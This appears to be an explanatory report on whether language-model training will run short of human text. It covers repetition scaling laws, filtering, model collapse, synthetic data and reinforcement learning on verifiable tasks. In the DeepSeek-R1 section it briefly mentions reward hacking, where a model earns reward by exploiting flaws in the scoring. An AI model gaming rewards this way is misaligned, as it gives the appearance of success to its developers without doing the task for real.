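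Elon Musk went further than Sutskever, claiming that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. The published figures don't support him, because Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 15% of the distinct usable text in the central estimate. But the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra didn't report how much text they used, so outsiders can't be sure how much of the stock the leading companies have used.

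Once developers had used all the text, they could still make progress for a while by making models larger. Epoch AI calculates that these gains would eventually level off at about what a hundredfold increase in compute would have brought if the supply of text had kept pace.

### Limits on access

Developers may not be allowed to use all the text that exists. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask some or all automated programs to stay away from certain pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that in less than a year, these files had newly restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, and in other major collections. The websites' terms of service placed some restriction on nearly 45% of the tokens.

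These restrictions protect new text more than old text. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined sites whose content was already in a dataset built from Common Crawl, and found about 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl obeys such files, so the owners had probably objected only after it copied their pages. Compliance is also voluntary, and publishers have accused several AI developers of ignoring the files.

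아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* reports that much of the remaining high-quality text is either under strict copyright control or very expensive, and cites lawsuits by the New York Times and groups of writers against OpenAI and others.

Even so, if developers had to give up 45% of the usable text, they would run out only about ten months sooner. The effect on quality could be larger. *Consent in Crisis* predicts that the restrictions will remove news and forums in particular and leave models with older material.

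New human writing is also getting harder to find. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to 凤凰网. This hardly affects the total amount of text, because the indexed web grows by only about 3%, or 15 trillion tokens, a year. It matters more for keeping models up to date, because old answers about software become obsolete.

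### Training on the same text again

The data-exhaustion argument is weakest where it assumes that used text is used up. A developer can run a model through the same text many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to measure how much the extra passes help. They fitted this law:

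$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that controls how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated text is almost as good as new. As R grows, D′ approaches U(1 + R*), so repetition can make a text worth at most about 16 times a single pass.

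| Passes | Equivalent in fresh text | Average value of a repeated pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | No repeats |
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | Approaches 0% |

There is strong evidence that training on the same text a few times works almost as well as training on new text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, while another of the same size was trained on 178 billion tokens once. The first model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

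But the law is too optimistic about heavy repetition. Under the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, yet some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models got worse when trained for 44 epochs. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorizes details of particular documents that don't help it predict new ones.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for this. The simplest version of their formula counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a term for the damage:

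$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{b}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty rises with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. In the most detailed version, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

They tested both laws by training the models each one predicted would be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the older law's model had 950 million parameters, made seven passes over the text, and reached a perplexity of 19.3 (lower is better). The new law's model had 2.2 billion parameters, made three passes, and reached 17.7. So a developer with a fixed amount of text and plenty of compute may do better to enlarge the model than to keep repeating the text.

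Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. Suppose a model goes through 1 billion tokens four times and ends with the loss that 3 billion fresh tokens would have given. The 3 billion repeated tokens were then worth 2 billion fresh ones, or two-thirds of a fresh token each. In their main experiments, tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' law, that drop takes about 25 passes.

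If each repeat is worth half as much as a pass over fresh text, one pass and four repeats are worth three fresh passes, which is within the range Epoch AI assumed. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens is therefore consistent with the newer results, but they leave little room to raise it through more repetition alone.

The best number of passes also depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more web text, about four passes remained best at every size. When they kept the text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers who have run out of text also have a fixed supply, so repetition will help them less as their models grow.

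Repeating each portion of text many times in a row was far worse than returning to it once in each pass through the data, and computer code could be repeated fewer times than books before the repetition did harm. But all of these models were much smaller than frontier models, and Chai and Xiong didn't use the standard defense against overfitting.

### Learning more from limited text

Weight decay makes memorization harder by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the standard amount cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

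Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With standard settings, their models eventually got worse as the researchers added parameters or passes over the data. When they tuned the weight decay, to as much as 30 times the usual value, larger models kept improving. An ensemble, in which they averaged the predictions of separately trained models, did better still.

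An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised this to 5.17 times. Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on mathematical text, starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens in the ordinary way. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But part of the gain came from better settings. Updating the model after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

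Better training seems to be the most promising way to stretch the supply, but the full method needs enormous compute. The Chinchilla rule would pair 200 million tokens with a model of about 10 million parameters. Each of the five models was 140 times that size and went through the text at least eight times, so the ensemble used more than 5,000 times the compute of a single Chinchilla-style run. If compute grows fourfold a year, an increase that large takes over six years. Weight decay alone roughly doubled data efficiency while adding almost no compute, and that doubling would delay exhaustion by about a year.

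It is also unclear whether these gains hold at the scale of frontier models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found no sign that the advantage was shrinking, but the usable web is tens of thousands of times larger.

Another proposal is to change what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of always predicting the next token. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that such models could train on the same text for up to 100 epochs with almost no loss of value. They estimated R* at about 500, compared with about 15 for ordinary models.

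Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that much of this advantage came from comparing against an ordinary model trained with too little weight decay. With standard weight decay, their diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. Hiding some of the words still helped when they added it to ordinary training with strong weight decay, but only as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text would have. That would delay running out of text by about four and a half months.

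### Filtering less strictly

Developers discard most of the web before training. DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset, keeps only 1–2% of its Common Crawl source. Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens, applied five common filters to it, and trained models of many sizes on each version. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

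Large models even benefited from extra web pages with all their words shuffled. A page with "France", "capital" and "Paris" in the wrong order still shows that the words are related. Large models also coped well with random strings of letters, probably because these are easy to tell apart from real text.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so models had to be trained on the same small amount of text many times. That makes it less surprising that the unfiltered sample did better. But Mohri and colleagues found the same pattern with larger samples and a looser filter. They predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens may become the best choice from about 10^30 FLOP. That is 20 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to run out of text, so it would come about two years too late to prevent a shortage.

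Researchers disagree about whether the best filter gets looser as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that it does. Keeping the top 3% of documents worked best with small compute budgets, but the fitted trend predicted that keeping the top 10% or 30%, depending on the dataset, would be best at 10^23 FLOP. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend and suggested that the other paper's result depended on extrapolation.

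If developers could use all web text instead of a fifth of it, the supply would last about 2.3 years longer. This is an upper limit, because the pages that filters now reject are probably less useful for training than the ones they keep.

### Images, video and private data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting each image and each second of video as about 30 tokens. By that measure, adding all of it to the indexed web's text would multiply the total by about 4.2 and delay the exhaustion of training data by two years. The measure is debatable, since a second of video contains far more raw information than 30 tokens of text, but nobody knows how much of that information would help a model write a proof or a contract. Some experiments have found that training on text and another kind of data together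 improves performance on both.

Code has been more clearly useful. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English text with Python code and saw no drop in its average score on 19 language tasks. They concluded that a developer could double its data by adding code and then repeat everything four times, for about eight times the original data. But developers already train on a lot of code, so they have probably already had much of this gain.

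Private writing is another large source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and other closed platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens, and messaging apps about another quadrillion. Using both would delay running out of text by about a year and a half. They doubt this text will be used, because training on private messages would gravely violate people's privacy and probably bring legal challenges. The text is also likely to be lower quality, and it is split among competing companies.

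OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects Musk's and Sutskever's claims partly on the grounds that AI is making more use of private data. Public text is only a small part of what people write, but to train a general-purpose model, a developer has to be able to bring the data together, and most private data is held where developers can't do that.

Paying people to write more wouldn't solve the problem either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a little less than one year's worth of distinct usable text at the scale of the present stock, and the need would double again the following year.

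### Can better methods keep up with demand?

In the best case, unfiltered text would multiply the supply by 5, ensembles by 3.75, and images and video by 4.2. Together they would multiply it by about 79 and delay exhaustion by a little over six years, to about 2034. They almost certainly won't combine so well, because rejected pages are less useful than good ones, and both unfiltered text and ensembles need much more compute.

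A one-time gain can't keep up forever with a need that doubles every year. The limit would stop mattering if compute grew more slowly, if developers could produce good data in proportion to their compute, or if models kept getting better at learning from the same amount of text. Algorithms are improving quickly, but Villalobos and colleagues don't know how much of that improvement comes from better use of data. If most of it does, the need for text could level off. They expect developers to overcome the shortage through some mix of data efficiency, synthetic data and learning from other kinds of data.

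People show that much better sample efficiency is possible. Yann LeCun, quoted in 아시아경제, points out that children don't become intelligent by reading trillions of words. He thinks they learn by interacting with the physical world, which gives them constant sights, sounds and feedback. Children are therefore strong evidence that intelligence doesn't require trillions of words, but weaker evidence that a model could learn as much from a small amount of text alone.

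## Can models learn from text written by other models?

Models can learn from text written by other models if the text carries information they don't already have. That information can come from a human-written source, a stronger model or a check that removes wrong answers. A model that trains only on its own unchecked output tends to get worse.

Developers with more computing power can produce more synthetic data, so if models learned as much from it as from human writing, the shortage of text would not slow developers down. One objection is that a model can't add information it lacks. What it writes depends only on its training data, its instructions and some random numbers. If no document gives the melting point of a new alloy, a model could write a billion pages about the alloy without revealing it.

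That is true of a model working without outside help, but developers usually provide some. The objection also doesn't account for how hard it is to use the information in a text. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a player learns more from studying good games than from rereading the rules.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when models learn from one another's output. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it write a new one, and so on for nine generations.

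The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34 on test articles. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original, the models got only slightly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

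Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare cases. In its late stage, their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a word has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each position in a text. A sample of a million words will not contain it about 37% of the time. A model that learns word frequencies only from a sample without the word gives it a probability of zero, and later models trained only on that model's output can't recover it. Common words last much longer because they are almost never missing from a large sample.

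Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how much longer common words survive than rare ones when each model is trained on text from the previous one. If a word appears m times in the original data, its chance of surviving k rounds of training is at least 1 − e^(−m/k). A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds, while a word that appears once has a 1% to 3% chance.

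Variety shrinks too, even in the simplest case. Take 100 numbers from a normal distribution and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers are a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average only 99% of the true variance. If we draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, fit again and keep repeating, the expected variance after k rounds is

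$$E[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 rounds, the average variance is about 37% of the original. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs that drift upwards raise the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance corrects the bias and keeps the average constant, but a typical run still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

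Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before this loss occurs grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million numbers per round, it would take about a million rounds, which is more generations of models than any company will train. Sampling error alone therefore does damage slowly when datasets are large, except to the rarest material. But real models also make errors that larger samples don't remove, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly or its training may not find the best fit.

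*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the loss of rare material most threatens languages and dialects with little written text, because models already assign them low probability. Filters that remove synthetic text could make this worse if they misclassify unusual human writing as machine-generated.

### Keeping the original data

In most of these experiments and calculations, each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that developers don't throw away their old data, and that the web accumulates new text on top of the old. They compared the two situations in linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that earlier models labelled. With d input variables, T examples per round and noise of variance σ², the error after n rounds is

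$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad \text{adding: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. Its middle column covers a compromise in which each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would be.

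| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger sets | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 |

They found much the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Loss rose from round to round when they replaced the stories with model-written text, and stayed level or fell when they added that text to the stories. It rose faster when they made the models favor likely words. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text by searching for the most probable continuation, which probably sped up the collapse they saw.

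The experiment shows that copies can stay close to their source, but it doesn't test whether they keep the full variety of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. With pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

Models can still get worse when there is a limit on the error. In the regression, the error ends up 64% higher than the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise points out that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on the real data.

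### Is even 1% too much?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem. They let the training set grow without limit while a fixed share p of it stays synthetic. In the simplest version of their regression model, the error is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \sigma^2\frac{d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of parameters, σ² the noise, and c² a measure of how wrong the synthetic examples are. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling. The paper concludes that a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause collapse.

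A small share of bad data does very little harm, but a large share soon makes further data nearly useless. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, a value of c² that they class as very low quality. If 1% of the data is bad, the floor is 0.0001, which doesn't become the larger term until the developer has 10,000 examples per parameter. If 30% is bad, the floor is 0.09, which becomes the larger term at about 11 examples per parameter.

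This finding is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, since an error can stay bounded without continuing to fall. It can also apply to human writing, because Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. Victorian novels would qualify if the test were on modern news.

The researchers also trained small GPT-2 models on a mixture of children's stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. With the imitations included, the models improved more slowly as the training data grew, and the researchers expected the improvement to level off eventually. But the model that wrote the imitations had learned from the same stories, so its imitations added no new information.

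Later work has narrowed down when collapse occurs. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that if developers keep the original data and each round of training uses enough data, models can stay accurate even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof assumes that small changes in a model's parameters make only small changes in its output, which they think is mostly true of neural networks. They also constructed artificial cases where this assumption fails and the second model is already badly wrong, even though the original data was kept.

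*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that, in a simple model of category frequencies, without fresh information from the real source, estimates only get worse. If each round includes some real data, the final estimate can be better than the first, even if the share of real data shrinks quickly, as long as the datasets grow fast enough.

Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" to mean different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four meanings, from error that grows without limit to a loss of variety. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that synthetic text on the web is unlikely to make future frontier models useless, but that the loss of rare cases is a serious concern. That seems right, because developers can keep their old copies of the web, but nobody knows how much rare material new copies will lose. Any such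 loss also gives an advantage to companies that collected their data before AI text became common, as Shumailov and colleagues note.

### Three ways to make useful synthetic data

Developers who make synthetic data on purpose usually bring in information from outside the model they are training.

| Method | What a model writes | Source of new information | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | An existing document in another form | The document | No facts beyond the document |
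| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | The stronger model | The student rarely overtakes its teacher |
| Generating and checking | Many attempts, of which only some are kept | The checker | The checker's own mistakes |

### Rephrasing

A developer can rephrase web text by giving a model a page and asking for the same content as, say, an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. This can remove clutter, though it adds no facts. It also gives the model being trained different wordings of the same facts, which should make it harder for that model to rely on memorizing any one of them.

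In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared training on rephrased pages with training on "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch on topics drawn from the web. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No faster |
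| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger datasets |
| All textbooks | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rephrased text was about 30%, and high shares hurt larger models more. Models trained on rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, but those trained on the textbooks showed some of the predicted damage. The study covers only one round of training, so it can't rule out damage that builds up over generations.

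If a developer needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens, and the need for text doubled every year, rephrasing would delay data exhaustion by about 2.3 to 3.3 years. The true delay is probably shorter, because Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, while developers already filter theirs and so already have some of this gain. *BeyondWeb*, a study of rephrased data by Datology AI, which sells data curation, shows how much the measured gain depends on the comparison. Training on its dataset was up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, but only 2.7 times faster than on an existing synthetic dataset from Nvidia.

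A bigger model doesn't necessarily rephrase better. Kang and colleagues got better results from a model with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) and found no benefit from using models with more than 1 billion parameters. The format mattered more, and tables, mathematics problems, FAQs and tutorials worked best. Most of the value probably comes from the original pages and the new format, since larger models should have done better if the gains came mainly from the rephrasing model's own knowledge.

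Rephrasing can also lose information. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) combines repeated real documents with many rephrasings of each. The rephrasings average 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection average 1,243. The shorter versions probably omit some details, which is a good reason to keep the originals in the mixture.

### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes examples for a weaker one (the student). The student can learn things that its own training data did not cover, because the teacher has learned from more data or with more computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that small students often make things up and fail on rare knowledge.

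Distillation is very useful to companies that are behind, but the company with the best model has no better model to copy. It can still let its own model spend more computation on each problem, then train the model to reach the same answers quickly. OpenAI's o1 solved more contest problems when OpenAI took the most common answer among many attempts, and a developer could train a model to give those answers on the first try. This adds no new information about the world, but the extra computation makes the model's existing knowledge easier to use. The most common answer can be wrong, in which case the model would learn the mistake.

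### Keeping only what passes a check

Recognizing a right answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, discard the failures and train on the rest. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, identifying it adds about 10 bits of information that the model didn't have.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic. A model trained on 10 million unchecked synthetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, which had learned from only a fiftieth as many. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. On a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect checker, a checker at about 0.6 was enough for the new model to outperform the one that generated its examples.

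What a model learns this way depends on what the checker has learned. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network rated how real the generated digits looked, and the generator trained on the best 10%. Its final image-quality score was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures (lower is better). But the best checker had also trained on those 60,000 pictures, so the generator was learning about them indirectly. With weaker checkers, image quality stopped improving early or even declined, and without a checker it became much worse.

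Yi and colleagues also proved, for linear regression, that repeated rounds of checking and retraining pull a model towards the checker's own estimates. If the checker is slightly biased, the model improves at first, then levels off or gets worse as it takes on the bias. Checking can reduce variety too, because easy cases pass more often. Yi and colleagues had to select the best images of each digit separately to stop the easiest digits from crowding out the others.

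So this method should work best in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests is almost always right. Training by reward relies on the same kind of check. The method is much harder to apply to history, law or advice, where the checker is usually a person or another model. Someone still has to check simple facts about the world by observation.

### How much synthetic data do developers use?

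Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose the most about training on model-written text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, reports that Nvidia had models rephrase about 2 trillion tokens of web text for one dataset. That is about 13% of the number of tokens Meta used for Llama 3. The Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning of its GLM-4.5 models. After pretraining, Hugging Face's own small model, SmolLM3, learned almost entirely from the output of two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

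Microsoft used textbook-style synthetic data in pretraining its Phi models. The developers say it particularly helps with reasoning, but acknowledge weaker factual recall and a greater risk of made-up answers. This trade-off may explain why textbook-style data did badly in Kang and colleagues' experiments, which measured how well models predict ordinary text rather than how well they reason.

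## Can reinforcement learning take the place of more human text?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can only partly take the place of more human text. It can make a model much better at tasks with checkable answers, without human-written solutions. But it starts with a model that has already learned from human text, and developers still pay people to create many of the tasks.

### How RL on verifiable tasks works

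A verifiable task is one whose answer a program can check. The training program gives the model such a task, samples many attempts and checks each one. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The best-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Each attempt earned points for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The program compared each attempt's reward, r, with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

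$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards an attempt or away from it. For a group of 16 attempts, ignoring the points for layout, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
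| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | None to discourage |

Reinforcement learning strongly reinforces a success when successes are rare. If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from it, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on human examples. Over 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, the model made 5.3 million attempts at about 208,000 different problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the contest on which o1 scored 74%, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's attempts also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the layout.

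This model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and further training. Answers to general requests can't be checked automatically, so DeepSeek trained other models to score them. It used the scores for preferred answers only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

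### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broadest case for this kind of learning. David Silver led the development of AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. A system that learns from the results of its own actions gets new data, and the data improves as the system does.

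One example from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rewards should come from the world rather than from expert opinion. An expert reading a cake recipe can only guess whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats the cake knows. A system that learns from the expert's guesses also can't discover a better recipe that the expert would dismiss. For a health assistant, the reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

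AlphaZero is the usual evidence that reinforcement learning can far exceed human skill. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games, and found strategies that changed how people play. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts its training time for chess at four hours.

But board games are unusually easy to practise. The rules provide a perfect simulator, and the result is clear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones in the real world. A health assistant might wait weeks to find out whether someone's heart rate had fallen, and it would still have to work out whether its advice was the cause.

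Mathematics is much closer to chess because a proof checker gives a clear answer quickly. The autumn's proofs fit Silver and Sutton's claim that systems can find things that human data doesn't contain. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or management, where each attempt is slow and the result is ambiguous.

### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL gives a model very little to learn from. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it passed supplies this much information:

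$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of one bit when p is 1/2. At a 99% success rate it is only 0.08 bits, so turning a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one takes a lot of training.

In pretraining, each new token supplies up to about 16 bits of information at first and roughly 3 bits once the model predicts well. An RL attempt may take 10,000 tokens to yield a single bit, so pretraining supplies about 30,000 times as much information per token. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million. The ratio grows as developers train models on longer tasks.

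Ord acknowledges that partial credit can supply more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. DeepSeek's figures show how much the second point matters. Its 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right. At 3 bits per token, that is the information in about 1.8 million tokens of text, or roughly a dozen novels. Yet the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 16% to 78%, a much larger gain than anyone would expect from training on another dozen novels.

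Later work suggests why so little information can have such a large effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model solved 10.0% and the RL version 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the RL version's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The score rose to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from RL.

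Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL version's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%. The base model evidently had much of the necessary skill already, and RL changed a few decisions about how to use it. A few million bits could be enough to change those decisions, but not to teach a model chemistry from nothing.

### Does RL only sharpen existing abilities?

If RL mostly changes how a model uses the skills it got from pretraining, those skills may limit how much RL can improve it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

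Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems out of 100, and no chance on the rest. After RL, it always solves 60 of the 100 and never solves the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, RL raises the score from 4.5% to 60%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves about 90 and the RL version still solves 60.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RL models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 problems it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

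The advantage formula explains why this happens. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, the problem has no effect on the model, so the hardest problems teach it least. RL also makes the model favor its most successful approaches, so it may stop trying an unusual one that another problem needs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved.

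Results from 2026 are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reproduced the crossover on a newer model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found it on most of their mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model almost never solved, RL improved the score with both one attempt and 1,024 attempts.

| Study | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | Up 2.1 points | 66.7% to 63.3% (64 attempts) |
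| Cheng and colleagues, BoxNet | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34% to 51% (1,024 attempts) |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary RL | Usually up | Down 0.5 points (256 attempts) |
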